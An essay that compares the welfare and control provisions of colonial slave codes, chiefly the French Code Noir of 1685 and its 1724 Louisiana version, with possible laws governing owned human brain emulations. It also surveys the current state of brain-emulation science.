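# Slave codes that protected and subordinated, and what they suggest about regulating owned human emulations

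## Slave codes and emulated workers

A slave code is a body of law that defines the status of enslaved people, how they may be controlled and punished, and the duties of their owners. European governments and colonial assemblies enacted dozens of them for the Americas between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, and the tradition goes back to Rome. Most of a typical code dealt with control, with rules on passes, weapons, gatherings, runaways and whipping. But many codes also required owners to feed and clothe their slaves, let them rest on Sundays, keep them when they grew too old to work, and refrain from certain tortures. The same statute could make a person property and also set a welfare floor, meaning a legal minimum of food, rest, care or freedom from pain that an owner must provide.

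The same pairing of protection and subordination could recur with emulated humans. Some neuroscientists are trying to build working computer models of whole brains. If they ever succeed with a human brain, the result might remember, reason and do skilled work much as the original person did, and it would run on a machine that somebody owns. Legislators who refused to call such a being a person might still balk at letting its owner torment it. Welfare rules would be the obvious compromise, modeled on animal law, which treats a horse as its owner's property but makes cruelty to it a crime. Slave codes are the longest trial of that compromise on human beings.

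### Chattel slavery and the main codes

Chattel slavery is slavery in which the law treats a human being as a chattel, meaning movable property that an owner can buy, sell and bequeath and a creditor can seize for debt. In the American colonies the condition lasted for life and passed from mother to child. An indentured servant, by contrast, owed a master several years' work and then went free. A serf in medieval western Europe was tied to an estate, and the lord could not ordinarily sell him away from it. The law did not always class slaves as movable property. Barbados reclassified them as real estate in 1668, mainly so that heirs would inherit a plantation and its workforce together, but planters went on selling people.

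The main codes, in order of date:

| Date | Law | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| 1st–2nd centuries AD | Rulings of the Roman emperors, notably Antoninus Pius (138–161) | To restrain owners who killed or brutalised slaves without cause, while leaving the owner's power otherwise whole. |
| About 1265 | *Siete Partidas*, the law book of Alfonso X of Castile | To give Castile one general body of law, with slavery as a small part of it; Spain later carried the book to the Americas. |
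| 1661 | Barbados act for the "better ordering and governing of Negroes" | To give planters a single set of rules for controlling a fast-growing African workforce; Jamaica and South Carolina borrowed from it. |
| 1685 | Code Noir, the edict of Louis XIV for the French Caribbean | To bring slavery in the islands under royal and Catholic authority. |
| 1724 | Code Noir for Louisiana | To extend the French rules to a new colony, with tighter limits on interracial marriage and on the freeing of slaves. |
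| 1740 | South Carolina's Negro Act | To prevent another rising like the Stono Rebellion of September 1739. |
| 1789 | Spanish royal instruction on the education, treatment and work of slaves | To set common duties for owners across the empire just as the crown was opening up the slave trade. |
| 1798–1834 | British amelioration laws | To improve slaves' conditions by law without ending slavery, a policy that London pushed hardest from 1823. |

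Slaves' welfare was a minor aim of most of these laws and the sole aim of none. The amelioration laws came closest, but some of the West Indian legislators who voted for them hoped to weaken the campaign for abolition.

Who wrote the codes also matters. The Barbados and South Carolina acts came from assemblies in which slave owners sat. The French and Spanish codes came from monarchs across the ocean, who wanted baptisms, Sunday rest and a say in how colonists ran their estates, which the planters did not always want. Louis XIV partly acknowledged the difficulty of ruling from a distance in the preamble to his 1685 edict, where he assures his officers of his constant presence although the islands lie "infinitely far from our normal abode" (English text from *The Code Noir (The Black Code)*, published by CHNM, a history centre at George Mason University).

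Despite the distance, the edict set the main lines for the policing of slavery until 1789, according to CHNM. In Louisiana it stayed on the books until the American purchase of 1803–1804, according to the National Park Service's *Transcription of "The Code Noir"*, though Spain had governed the colony since the 1760s and had brought its own slave law. Staying on the books is a weak test of a code's effect, because a code is good evidence of what lawmakers wanted but much poorer evidence of what happened on an estate.

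### What a brain emulation would be

A human brain emulation, or emulation for short, is a running computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. It differs from a chatbot both in modelling a particular brain and in how it produces its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopts Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 distinction between a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, and an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes to a chosen level of biological detail.

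Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine what the diarist's brain was like. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

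An emulation of a trained surgeon or translator would therefore come with the training, which is its commercial appeal, but also with the rest of the person, including attachments, fears, and some idea of what it is to be free. The original would most likely be dead, because mapping a brain finely enough to see its synapses, the junctions between neurons, currently requires fixing the tissue with chemicals after death and slicing it into sections tens of nanometres thick.

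Four things could happen to an emulation that have never happened to a human worker.

Whoever holds an emulation's file could copy it and run a second instance, or a thousand, each with the same memories up to the moment of copying and a separate life afterwards. An operator could also pause the emulation and restart it a minute or a decade later, and it would have experienced nothing in between.

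An emulation's speed factor is the number of days it experiences for each calendar day. At a speed factor of 1 it keeps pace with the people around it, and at 100 it would live through a century in one calendar year. The factor can also fall below 1. Japanese researchers ran a model of a human-sized cerebellum, with 68 billion simplified neurons, on 82,944 nodes of the K supercomputer. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it ran 578 times slower than real time, which is a speed factor of about 0.0017, or about two and a half minutes of brain activity per day.

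The last is editing, which means changing the contents of the model, for example by removing a memory, dulling boredom or strengthening loyalty to a client. Any program can be copied or paused with almost no extra work, and speed depends largely on hardware, but editing would require knowing which of many trillions of synapses do what. A clumsy edit might amount to a brain injury. Editing could arrive long after the other three, or never become precise.

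### How far the science has come

No human emulation exists. Nor does an emulation of a mouse, and specialists would dispute that anyone has properly emulated a fly.

Complete wiring maps, known as connectomes, exist only for very small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten for the worm *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons, and a handful for the fruit fly. One fly map, which researchers announced in September 2026, covers the 166,700 neurons in a male's brain and nerve cord (WebWire, *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*). The largest piece of human brain mapped at the same resolution is about one cubic millimetre of cortex removed during epilepsy surgery, or 0.00007 per cent of a brain. Software identified roughly 16,000 cells in it. In the original release, human reviewers had fully checked 104 of them, which took more than three and a half hours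 per neuron.

Cost explains much of this. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and paying people to correct the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. Better software has since been reducing the cost of correction. A human brain is about a thousand times larger than a mouse brain.

A wiring map also doesn't fully describe a working brain. It records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but omits each connection's exact strength and delay, and the electrical properties of individual cells. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains this in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), a response to a wave of online videos in which enthusiasts had apparently set fly brains to playing video games. He concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code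 he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and in several, a separately trained program produced the behavior.

The most serious attempt so far came in March 2026, when Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, ran a model of 139,255 fly neurons inside a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. The model has no rules for changing its own connections, so it cannot form memories. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) focuses on this limit, which is a large gap for labour because a worker who cannot form memories cannot learn a job.

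Larger models exist, but they do not reproduce any particular person's brain. One team has simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on a cluster of graphics processors, and *CerebroSim* (2026) takes whole-brain simulation to the scale of 100 trillion synapses. Because nobody has a synapse-level map of a whole human brain to load into such a machine, these runs show only that computers can handle signaling at that scale. The "digital twin" that Stanford University announced in November 2026 would also be a simulation in the sense above, even if it were very successful. Its builders plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

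In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimated that full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish were three to eight years away, and a human emulation "likely a few decades" away. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* describes measurement as a bigger bottleneck than computing power, since no one has yet recorded the whole brain of any organism at the level of single cells. Emulation could arrive earlier or later than these estimates. AI already does much of the work of tracing neurons and may speed up the rest. But nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and if it needs individual molecules, the task will be far larger.

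### Owning, leasing and employing

Suppose someone produces an emulation of a skilled translator. The law could treat the emulation in at least three ways.

A company might own an emulated worker. It would hold title to the stored file and every running copy, and could sell, duplicate or delete them like other software, within whatever limits the law set. Or the company might keep the title and lease her to a law firm, which would pay monthly for her work and return her at the end of the term. The law firm's interest in her would be shorter than the owner's, a familiar problem with rented property. She does not agree to anything in either case. In the third arrangement, she is an employee who is a party to the contract, earns her own wages, can refuse or resign, and can go to court if she isn't paid.

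Whether an emulation is owned, leased or employed, she needs a host, the person or company that controls the hardware on which she runs. The owner, lessee and host may be one firm or three. A host can pause an employed emulation, slow her down or copy her, whatever her contract provides. An employer who is also the host would hold powers over staff that no human employer has, so "employment" on paper might be close to ownership. Leasing raises a different difficulty, since a duty to treat her decently could fall on the company that owns her, the firm giving the orders or the operator of the machines, and each could say the duty belonged to the others.

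The hard case is an owned or leased emulation whom the law protects but gives no rights of her own. Inspectors might check her hours, and a statute might forbid her owner to cause her pain, but she could not sue, refuse or leave. Can minimum standards of treatment protect a being with a human mind but no rights against its owner?

Saying that an emulation "has a human mind" assumes that it is conscious. An emulation might behave exactly like a person and feel nothing, and Zanichelli and colleagues expressly leave consciousness out of their survey. A welfare floor would protect nobody if emulations feel nothing, but if they do feel, lawmakers will want to know how such floors have worked in the past. Slavery left a long record of this, but it concerns human beings who ate, fell ill, had children and ran away, and whose humanity was never in real doubt. Anything the record suggests about emulations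 is therefore an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on how closely emulations resemble those people.

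## How the Code Noir made people property and set limits on owners

The edict that Louis XIV signed in March 1685 has 60 articles. It first covered Martinique, Guadeloupe and Saint-Christophe (now St Kitts), and the crown extended it to Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) in 1687 and to French Guiana in 1704. The name "Code Noir" first appeared on a Paris edition of 1718, according to *« Code Noir » (The Black Code)*, a short history from the French national library (BnF).

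Nobody is sure of the Code Noir's exact wording. The legal historian Jean-François Niort explains in the *Introduction* (2015) to his book on the Code that two manuscript copies are known, and that the old versions share the same basic scheme but differ even in their titles. He and Jérémy Richard had earlier compared the early editions in *L'Édit royal de mars 1685 touchant la police des îles de l'Amérique* (2010). Some of the differences affect what an owner owed.

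The English translation on the National Park Service site leaves out articles 20 to 26, which contain all the rules on rations, clothing and complaints. Prault's *Le Code noir* (1742), an early printed collection of colonial law, prints them in French, and Hurlus's *Code noir* (2021) gives the whole edict in modern spelling.

### Slaves as movables

Article 44 makes slaves *meubles*, or movables, the French counterpart of chattels. Under the same article, they become part of a married couple's common property, and heirs divide them equally, with nothing extra for the eldest. A lender with a mortgage cannot claim them from a buyer. Under article 12, the children of two married slaves belong to the mother's owner if the parents have different owners.

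A plantation without its workers was worth little, however, so the drafters made exceptions. Creditors could not seize slaves aged 14 to 60 who worked on a plantation unless they also seized the plantation, or unless the debt was the unpaid price of those slaves (48). Babies born while a court held a bankrupt estate went to the debtor if he satisfied his creditors some other way, and otherwise to whoever bought the estate (50). According to BnF, field slaves, who were the majority, usually passed from owner to owner as fixtures of the land. Barbados had reached much the same result by classing slaves as real estate. The rule that slaves were movables apparently still needed confirming in 1705, when a Paris magistrate certified that it applied to Black slaves in America. His ruling is listed in the contents of the Libraires Associés' *Code noir* (1743).

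A slave could own nothing (28). Whatever he earned or received as a gift belonged to his master, his children could inherit none of it, and his promises were void because the law held him incapable of making a contract. Yet article 29 implies that some slaves ran shops. It makes the master liable for deals a slave made on the master's orders or while managing the master's business, since otherwise nobody would have traded with the shop.

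Article 40 dealt with an awkward incentive. A master who reported his slave for a capital crime stood to lose a valuable asset, so he might keep quiet. The edict therefore had two leading inhabitants value the slave before the execution, and the master received that price, provided he had no part in the crime. The intendant, the king's chief civil administrator, raised the money through a levy on every taxable slave in the colony. (The National Park Service translation has the master paying the price, which reverses the point of the rule.)

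### The slave as a defendant

The rules on control depend on slaves being able to understand a threat. Slaves of different masters could not gather by day or night, even for a wedding. The minimum penalty was whipping and a fleur-de-lis brand, and judges could order death for repeated offences (16). A slave who struck his master, his mistress or their children in the face, or hard enough to bruise or draw blood, was to be put to death (33). A runaway still missing a month after his owner reported him had his ears cut off and was branded on one shoulder. The second time, the executioner cut his hamstring and branded the other shoulder, and the third time he was put to death (38).

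Under article 32, the courts could try a slave without making his master a party to the case, unless the master was an accomplice. Ordinary judges heard the case first, and appeals went to the colony's Sovereign Council. The formalities were the same as for free people, so an accused slave had, at least on paper, the same procedural protections.

If a slave stole a sheep, a judge could have him beaten and branded (article 36), which treated him as responsible for a crime. Article 37 also required the master to either compensate the victim or hand over the slave, and gave him three days to choose. If the master handed him over, the slave was treated as property that could be used to pay for the same crime he had been tried for.

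French law relied on the slave's ability to reason whenever it punished him or let him tend a shop. That ability made him subject to legal duties but brought him few rights, because the law classed him as movable property.

### What an owner had to provide

Article 22 sets the weekly food ration. Owners had to give every slave aged ten or over two and a half pots, by local measure, of cassava flour, or three cassava loaves instead, along with two pounds of salt beef or three pounds of fish. Weaned children under ten were due half. In Prault's edition, the loaves must weigh at least two and a half pounds each, for a total of at least seven and a half pounds of bread a week. The text that Hurlus prints omits the word "each", so an owner could argue that he owed only a third of that.

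The drafters anticipated evasion and barred owners from substituting cane spirit for the food (23). Owners also could not stop feeding slaves and give them a free day to fend for themselves, though planters widely did this anyway (24). Each slave was to have two linen outfits a year or about five metres of cloth, whichever the master preferred (25). Owners had to support slaves who were old or sick, whether or not the illness was curable, and an owner who abandoned one owed the hospital six sols a day for the slave's upkeep (27). Nobody could make slaves work on Sundays or Catholic feast days, from midnight to midnight (6), but the edict set no maximum hours for other days.

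The Code's rules on violence are much less exact than its rules on cassava rations. Masters could chain slaves and beat them with rods or cords "when they believe" that the slaves deserved it (42), which left the judgment to the master, and no article caps the number of strokes. Article 42 does forbid torture and mutilation, on pain of criminal proceedings and confiscation of the slave. Unless another article assigned them elsewhere, confiscated slaves went to the crown rather than going free, with a third of their value going to the island's hospital (60). The edict outlawed only private mutilation, and it directed the king's courts to cut off runaways' ears.

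Royal officers had to prosecute a master or overseer who killed a slave, and to punish him according to "the atrocity of the circumstances" (43). This left the penalty to the judge, although death was mandatory for a slave who bloodied his master's nose. The article also let local officers discharge an acquitted master without a pardon from the king. In France, even a killer with a good excuse ordinarily had to apply for a royal pardon, so the colonies lost that check.

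Article 47 prohibited owners from separately selling a husband, wife and their children below puberty if they all belonged to the same owner. An owner who split a family forfeited the members he had kept, and the buyer of the others received them at no extra cost. The buyer therefore had a reason to enforce the rule. This made it better designed than most of the protective rules, whose enforcement mostly depended on a royal officer who gained nothing by antagonizing planters. But children lost the protection at puberty, and it never covered couples with different owners.

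The edict also allowed any owner aged 20 or older to free a slave without giving reasons (Article 55), and it gave freed people the same rights as people born free (Article 59). Article 54 required people who ran an estate without owning it, such as leaseholders, to govern its slaves like good fathers of a family.

### Complaints without standing

A slave whose master did not feed, clothe or maintain him could report this to the royal prosecutor in a written statement. The prosecutor was then to proceed against the master at no cost to the slave, and could also act on information from others. The same procedure applied to "barbarous and inhuman" treatment (26). Prault's edition of this article also lists *crieries* ("shoutings"), where the later Louisiana text has *crimes*. One is probably a copyist's slip, and the difference matters little in practice.

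Four articles later, the edict took away most of the value of this procedure. Slaves could not be witnesses in civil or criminal cases. If a judge did hear a slave, he could use the statement only as a lead to other evidence, and could not draw any presumption or even conjecture from it (30). Slaves also could not be parties to a case (31), so they had no standing, the legal capacity to bring a case in one's own name.

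A prosecutor who took up a complaint about hunger therefore needed other evidence that the food had not arrived. On a remote estate, the free people who could testify were mostly the owner's relatives, employees and neighbours. The case of Nicolas Lejeune, a Saint-Domingue planter accused in 1788 of torturing slaves, would show how much a prosecution depended on such witnesses. The edict created a duty to feed slaves, but the prosecutor decided whether to enforce it. Slaves therefore lacked a claim-right, which is a right whose holder is owed a duty and can demand its performance or a remedy.

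Article 31 also contains the most important textual variant. After barring slaves from being parties, Prault's version continues with a stray phrase about pursuing reparation for outrages against slaves, but doesn't name anyone to pursue it. The National Park Service translation turns the phrase into a general promise that compensation "shall be pursued". The missing words probably survive in article 25 of the Louisiana edict, which *The Code Noir of 1724* (Palmer, 2019) prints in French and English. That article reserves to masters the right to sue for injuries to their slaves. On that reading, an owner could recover damages if a neighbour broke his slave's arm, as he could for other damaged property, but only the prosecutor could act if the owner broke it himself.

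### The Louisiana version of 1724

The Louisiana edict repeats most of the 1685 text, often word for word. The table lists the main changes that affect protection and status, with article numbers in brackets.

| Subject | 1685, Caribbean | 1724, Louisiana |
|---|---|---|
| Food and clothing | Fixed quantities (22, 25) | The colony's Superior Council sets provisional amounts and advises the king (18) |
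| Abandoned invalids | Owner owes the hospital six sols a day (27) | Eight sols, secured on the owner's plantation even after he sells it (21) |
| Torture and mutilation | Masters may not inflict them (42) | No subject may inflict them or have others do so, on any pretext (38) |
| Slaves as witnesses | No value as evidence (30) | Allowed if indispensable and no white witness exists, but never for or against their master (24) |
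| Marriage | A single free man may marry his own slave, which frees her and their children (9) | Whites may not marry Black people; the exception survives only for free Black men (6) |
| Freeing a slave | Any owner aged 20, without reasons (55) | Owners aged 25, with the Council's permission (50) |
| Freed people | Same rights as the freeborn (59) | No gifts or legacies from whites (52); re-enslavement if they cannot pay the fine for sheltering runaways (34) |

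Some of the protections improved. The ban on torture became broader, and officers now had to prosecute mutilation as well as killing (39). The lien for the hospital was also an advance, because the hospital could collect from the land whoever owned it. The new rule on witnesses helped mistreated slaves less, because it did not let them testify against their owners, the people they most needed to testify against.

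Meanwhile it became harder to free a slave, and race counted for more. Officials said they required the Council's permission because some "mercenary" owners sold slaves their freedom, and slaves stole to raise the price. If an owner freed a slave without permission, the Company of the Indies, which ran the colony, could confiscate the slave. Lawmakers evidently saw no conflict between raising the minimum standard of welfare for slaves and lowering their status.

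### Martinique, Paris or Rome

The law of France itself did not provide for slavery. Colbert, the minister responsible for the colonies, admitted in 1681 that the subject was "new and unknown" in the kingdom. On 30 April of that year, the king told his two senior officials in the Antilles, the intendant Jean-Baptiste Patoulet and the governor-general, the comte de Blénac, to prepare a law. Palmer (1996), in *The Origins and Authors of the Code Noir*, uses their working papers to reconstruct what they did.

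In December Blénac set out his views under nine headings, and Patoulet replied three days later. Blénac wanted an inspectorate on each island to monitor how owners treated slaves. He also wanted to outlaw two cruel punishments that colonists called *la brimballe* and *le hamac* (the hammock), which Patoulet did not think too harsh. The final edict left out the inspectorate. It did provide for two inspectors in every market, but their job was to check the goods that slaves brought to sell and the passes that went with them (20).

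Both men also agreed that the law should fix a minimum of food and clothing. The reason they gave in these notes was the shrinking white population. Hungry slaves ran off and stole from poor white farmers, who then sold their property and left the islands. Palmer concludes that efficiency came first and decency was not part of the original discussion. The notes are direct evidence of what persuaded the drafters, but one set of notes can't prove that nobody involved cared about hunger.

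A full draft followed on Saint-Christophe in 1683. Colbert died that year, and his son took over the ministry and supervised the final stage, so the "Colbert" at the foot of the edict refers to the son.

Palmer was responding to Alan Watson, a historian of Roman law, who had described the Code as royal legislation made in France and based mainly on Roman principles. Palmer replied that colonists and administrators had been making slave law through custom and local regulation for fifty years, and that the Code built on it. He warned against assuming that "every parallel is a provenance". In *The Origins of the Code Noir Revisited*, Watson (1997) conceded that he had never investigated the drafting and had assumed it took place in Paris because the edict was dated from there. He still thought his own view closer to the truth and called Palmer's conclusion "deeply misleading". Palmer observed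 that the scholars who find Roman influence in the Code are usually specialists in Roman law, and Watson answered that comparative lawyers play down that influence because Roman law is hard to learn.

Palmer makes the stronger case about where the work began, and Niort agrees that most of the rules were already in force in the colonies. It is harder to tell how much the Code owes to Roman law. Roman law also let an owner surrender an offending slave instead of paying damages, and it had a developed law on slaves who traded for their masters. These rules look like borrowings, though a planter society might have arrived at them independently. The required rations of cassava and salt beef did not come from Roman law. Quite possibly officials in the islands supplied most of the content, and educated lawyers in the islands and in France supplied some Roman forms. Palmer has not changed his position.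 ESCLH's *JUST PUBLISHED* (2012), a notice of his later book, describes the book as overturning the view that Rome was the model.

The dispute over the code's origins has some bearing on how far to trust a code's protections. If the ration rule came from worry about stolen chickens, its Roman ancestry would be poor evidence of humane intent. That would weaken one school's view that Roman ancestry made French and Spanish slave law more humane than English slave law.

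### What the protections were for

The philosopher Louis Sala-Molins brought the Code back to public attention in 1987 with *Le Code Noir ou le calvaire de Canaan*. He called the Code the most monstrous legal text of modern times. As Niort summarises it, he argues that article 44 turns a human being into a thing, and that the whole text is incoherent because other articles allow this thing to be baptised, married and freed. On this view, writing any rules for slavery gave an atrocity the dignity of law, and the ration and the ban on torture mitigate nothing because they helped make the arrangement look lawful. In a 2017 lecture, *Code noir*, Sala-Molins complained that a "light" reading had since taken hold with official approval.

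In French politics, the harsher reading has largely prevailed. President Jacques Chirac claimed in 2006 that the Code treated the slave like a chair. The edict lost its force when France abolished slavery in 1848, but no parliament had expressly repealed it. The lower house voted to repeal it on 28 May 2026, in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi portant abrogation du « code noir »* (2026), and the Senate gave final approval on 20 October, as France-Guyane's *Code noir* (2026) reported. Senators voted 320 to none, with 18 abstentions, according to Kommersant's *Сенат Франции отменил регулирующий рабство «Черный кодекс» XVII века* (2026).

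Niort thinks the chair comparison is bad legal history. His chapter *Le Code Noir fait de l'esclave une chose* ("The Code Noir makes the slave a thing") takes its title from the popular belief it argues against. He grants that the Code was morally monstrous, but he thinks the charge of incoherence depends on the modern idea that every human being is automatically a legal person. Seventeenth-century lawyers, like the Romans, instead saw personality as a set of capacities that the law granted to different people in different degrees. Jean Domat, whose treatise on civil law appeared four years after the Code, began from a natural law common to all men but kept the word "person" for a man's legal status. The slave of 1685 was therefore a human being without legal personality, and a thing only for purposes such as sale and inheritance. He acquired full personality when his master freed him. The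 automatic link between being human and being a legal person came later, with the Declaration of the Rights of Man in 1789 and, more clearly, the Universal Declaration of 1948.

Niort argues convincingly that the Code was coherent. A lawyer of the time could have accepted both halves of it without seeing a contradiction. But a coherent statute can still legitimise an atrocity, so this does not answer Sala-Molins's other charge. If anything, Niort's account makes the Code a more troubling precedent, because it means lawmakers could fully acknowledge someone's humanity, and rely on it daily, without concluding that nobody should own him. A legislature might likewise accept that an emulation thinks and suffers and still let a company own her.

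The legal historian Malick Ghachem offers a third account in *The Old Regime and the Haitian Revolution* (2012), where he reads the limits on owners as prudence. Officials and jurists feared that unchecked cruelty would provoke slaves to revolt and ruin the colony, so restraining a brutal master protected the others. BnF's history similarly describes a crown that subjugated slaves while containing their owners' power. Blénac and Patoulet's reasoning about food also fits, although they worried more about theft and white emigration than revolt. Prudence doesn't explain the rule that baptised slaves must be buried in consecrated ground (14) or the ban on forcing slaves to marry (11), since neither did much for public order. Those rules make more sense as the work of a Catholic king who believed that slaves had souls.

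For food and physical safety, though, Ghachem's explanation seems the strongest. It suggests that these protections would be weakest when mistreatment caused no trouble outside the estate. Hunger that sent slaves into a neighbour's provision grounds was a problem for the colony, but officials had far less reason to pursue a master whose slaves were too frightened or too weak to leave.

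## Minimum rations, working hours and limits on punishment in practice

Food is the easiest of an owner's duties to state as a number. Article 22 of the Code Noir specifies rations precisely enough to calculate how many calories an owner provided if he followed it exactly.

### What the ration was worth

The calculation uses a French pound of about 490 grams and rounded modern values of about 3.4 kilocalories per gram for dry cassava bread, 2 for salt beef, and 2.9 for fully dried salt cod. The bread, beef and cod of 1685 surely varied.

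| Weekly ration for anyone aged ten or over | Weight | Assumed calories per gram | Calories per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cassava loaves of 2.5 pounds each | 3,670 g | 3.4 | 1,780 |
| Two pounds of salt beef | 980 g | 2.0 | 280 |
| Or three pounds of dried salt fish | 1,470 g | 2.9 | 610 |
| Total with beef | | | 2,060 |
| Total with fish | | | 2,390 |

Nutritionists estimate an adult's energy needs by multiplying the energy the body uses at rest by a factor for activity. A man of 60 kilograms uses about 1,600 calories a day at rest and a woman of 55 kilograms about 1,300. For heavy manual labour the factor is roughly 2 to 2.4. At 2.25, the man needs 3,600 calories a day and the woman 2,900. The beef ration supplied about 57 per cent of his needs and 71 per cent of hers. The fish ration supplied more, at 66 and 82 per cent, but only if the fish was dry.

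Other assumptions would change the totals but still leave a shortfall. Pure starch has about 4 calories per gram, so even loaves with no water or fibre would have raised the beef ration to only about 2,380 calories. A small woman doing lighter work might have managed on the fish ration, but a man cutting cane would have lost weight until he could no longer keep up with the work.

The beef ration also provided too little protein, about 30 grams a day when a 60-kilogram adult needs about 50. BnF's *The Dietary Regimes of the Enslaved in the French Caribbean* describes repeated crises of malnutrition and high mortality in the French colonies because they lacked a stable source of protein. Salt beef from Ireland was often scarce, and the salt fish was often a grade that European buyers had rejected.

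The drafters almost certainly meant that each loaf should weigh 2.5 pounds, though Hurlus's text also allows the reading that all three together should. If the three loaves together weighed 2.5 pounds, bread would supply about 590 calories a day and the whole ration about 870, too little for anyone to do field work for long. The flour that owners could give instead is further evidence for 2.5 pounds per loaf. If the local pot was close to the Paris one, two and a half pots of flour weighed roughly 3 kilograms. That is fairly near the 3.7 kilograms that three loaves of 2.5 pounds would weigh, and far from the 1.2 kilograms of bread in the other reading.

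Article 22 let owners replace the bread with "equivalent" things and the meat with other things "in proportion", without saying whether to compare them by weight, price or nourishment. An owner who compared by weight could replace a pound of cassava bread with a pound of fresh yam, which has about a third of the calories.

### A free day instead of food

Slaves on such a ration needed gardens or some other source of food, even on an estate that obeyed the law. Article 24 prohibited owners from giving slaves a day to work for themselves instead of feeding them, but it did not prohibit gardens.

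Before the Code banned the practice, planters were already giving enslaved workers plots of land and a day off to tend them instead of supplying food. BnF traces this "Brazilian system" to Dutch sugar planters who moved to the Caribbean after losing north-eastern Brazil to the Portuguese in 1654. It finds negligible evidence that anyone enforced the Code against this practice or other neglect.

Planters liked the arrangement because it saved them the cost of imported beef. In exchange, they gave up one working day in six and the use of land that was usually marginal for export crops. As sugar and then coffee prices rose, planters grew less food themselves, so the colonies came to depend more on these plots.

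The exchange also transferred risk from the owner to the slave. Article 22 required owners to provide food even after a drought or when a slave was too ill to stand, whereas under the Brazilian system a failed crop or a week of fever could leave a slave with nothing to eat.

Gardens also made breaches of the ration rule harder to spot. Owners could allow gardens in addition to the ration, so an official who saw slaves tending a garden had seen nothing illegal.

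Slaves were not always worse off with a plot. They chose their own crops, including yams, peas and plantains, and many kept chickens or pigs. Some sold food at market and built up savings that the Code said they could not own. A slave with good land might well have preferred it to a weekly ration of reject fish. But the owner decided how good the land was, how far away it was, and whether slaves still got their day off during the harvest.

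Jamaica's legislators accepted the same practice. An act of the late eighteenth century let owners feed their slaves from provision grounds, and required those without suitable land to supply food worth two shillings and sixpence a week for each slave. Because the sum was fixed, it would buy less food if prices rose.

### A fixed ration or a local council

Louisiana's edict of 1724 dropped the fixed ration and left the amounts to the colony's Superior Council until the king decided. This was reasonable, because frost kills cassava and the Caribbean ration would have made little sense on the Mississippi. The edict kept the ban on giving slaves a free day in place of rations (19) and extended the ban on substituting spirits for food to cover clothing as well.

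Article 26 of the 1685 edict let slaves report an owner who did not feed and clothe them as the edict ordered, and the edict listed the amounts. The matching Louisiana article, in the text that Palmer prints, leaves out the reference to what the king had ordered, so slaves lost that benchmark. A slave in Martinique could in principle complain that he received two loaves when the law required three, while a slave in Louisiana had to say that his owner was not feeding him, or find out what the council had last decided. The council also sat among the owners whose costs it was setting.

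No law in Berbice or Demerara-Essequibo, two British colonies in what is now Guyana, fixed a yearly amount of cloth for enslaved people, according to Akinkunmi (2022) in *They were laid down and flogged, their coats are stained with blood*. Without a fixed amount, allowances could vary widely, from two loincloths and a jacket for men on some estates to sixteen yards of cloth in 1829, about three times the French minimum.

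In February 1819, a man named Kees and several others complained to the Fiscal of Berbice, the colony's chief legal officer, that their mistress had given them no new clothing for two years. He fined her more than 500 guilders. When her slaves complained again in 1820 and 1823, he took no action. Because the law did not specify how much clothing an owner had to provide, she was clearly in breach only if she provided none, and even then the penalty depended on the official.

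The French ration was too low and widely ignored, so a fixed ration does not guarantee that anyone is fed. But it does let people who receive less than the ration know that their owner has broken the law.

### Fifteen hours a day

Neither French code limited the hours of an ordinary working day. South Carolina did so in its Negro Act of 1740, transcribed in *An act for better ordering* (2016). According to section 44, many owners worked their slaves so hard that the slaves lacked "sufficient time for natural rest". The section set a maximum of 15 hours' work in any 24 from 25 March to 25 September, and 14 hours for the rest of the year. Another section prohibited most Sunday work, so the legal maximum was 90 hours a week in summer and 84 in winter.

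These limits were looser than they look. Charleston has a little over 14 hours of daylight at midsummer and about 10 at midwinter, so an owner could keep people in the fields from sunrise to sunset on every working day of the year without reaching the cap. It mattered only for work done in the dark. Section 44 does not mention meals or the walk to the fields. If those did not count as work, they had to fit into the remaining nine or ten hours, along with cooking, childcare and sleep.

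The fine for overwork was between £5 and £20 in local money. When the colony executed a slave, the Act compensated the owner according to a valuation of up to £200, ten times the maximum fine. For Sunday work, an owner paid £5 "for every slave" involved, but section 44 fined him for overwork "for every time" he offended, so keeping fifty people at work until midnight might have counted as one offence.

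A cap on hours also does not limit the pace of work. Many managers in Demerara set daily tasks. In August 1829, a man called Paris complained that his manager put him in the stocks every night if he had not finished thirty beds of sugar cane. Remus, from the same estate, said that his task left him no time to eat. A shorter legal day would have helped these men only if the manager had also reduced the task.

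### Counting lashes

The edict of 1685 banned torture and mutilation by owners but set no maximum number of strokes for an ordinary beating. Planters went on torturing slaves, and on 30 December 1712 the king repeated the ban with a fine of 500 livres for each violation. According to the ordinance, quoted in *Prosecuting Torture* (Ghachem, 2011), the king was distressed by planters' "unheard cruelty", which left its victims unable to work for long periods and frightened other slaves into running away.

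The ordinance prohibited torture by an owner's "private authority" and required planters to leave suspected criminals to the courts. Those courts could order torture under the criminal procedure of 1670, which also applied in Saint-Domingue. The offence was therefore partly that a planter had done what only the king's judges could do. A judge might have been more willing to impose a fixed fine on a neighbour than to confiscate his slaves, which was the penalty under the edict of 1685. Even so, Ghachem came across only a handful of prosecutions for violence against slaves in the colony's records.

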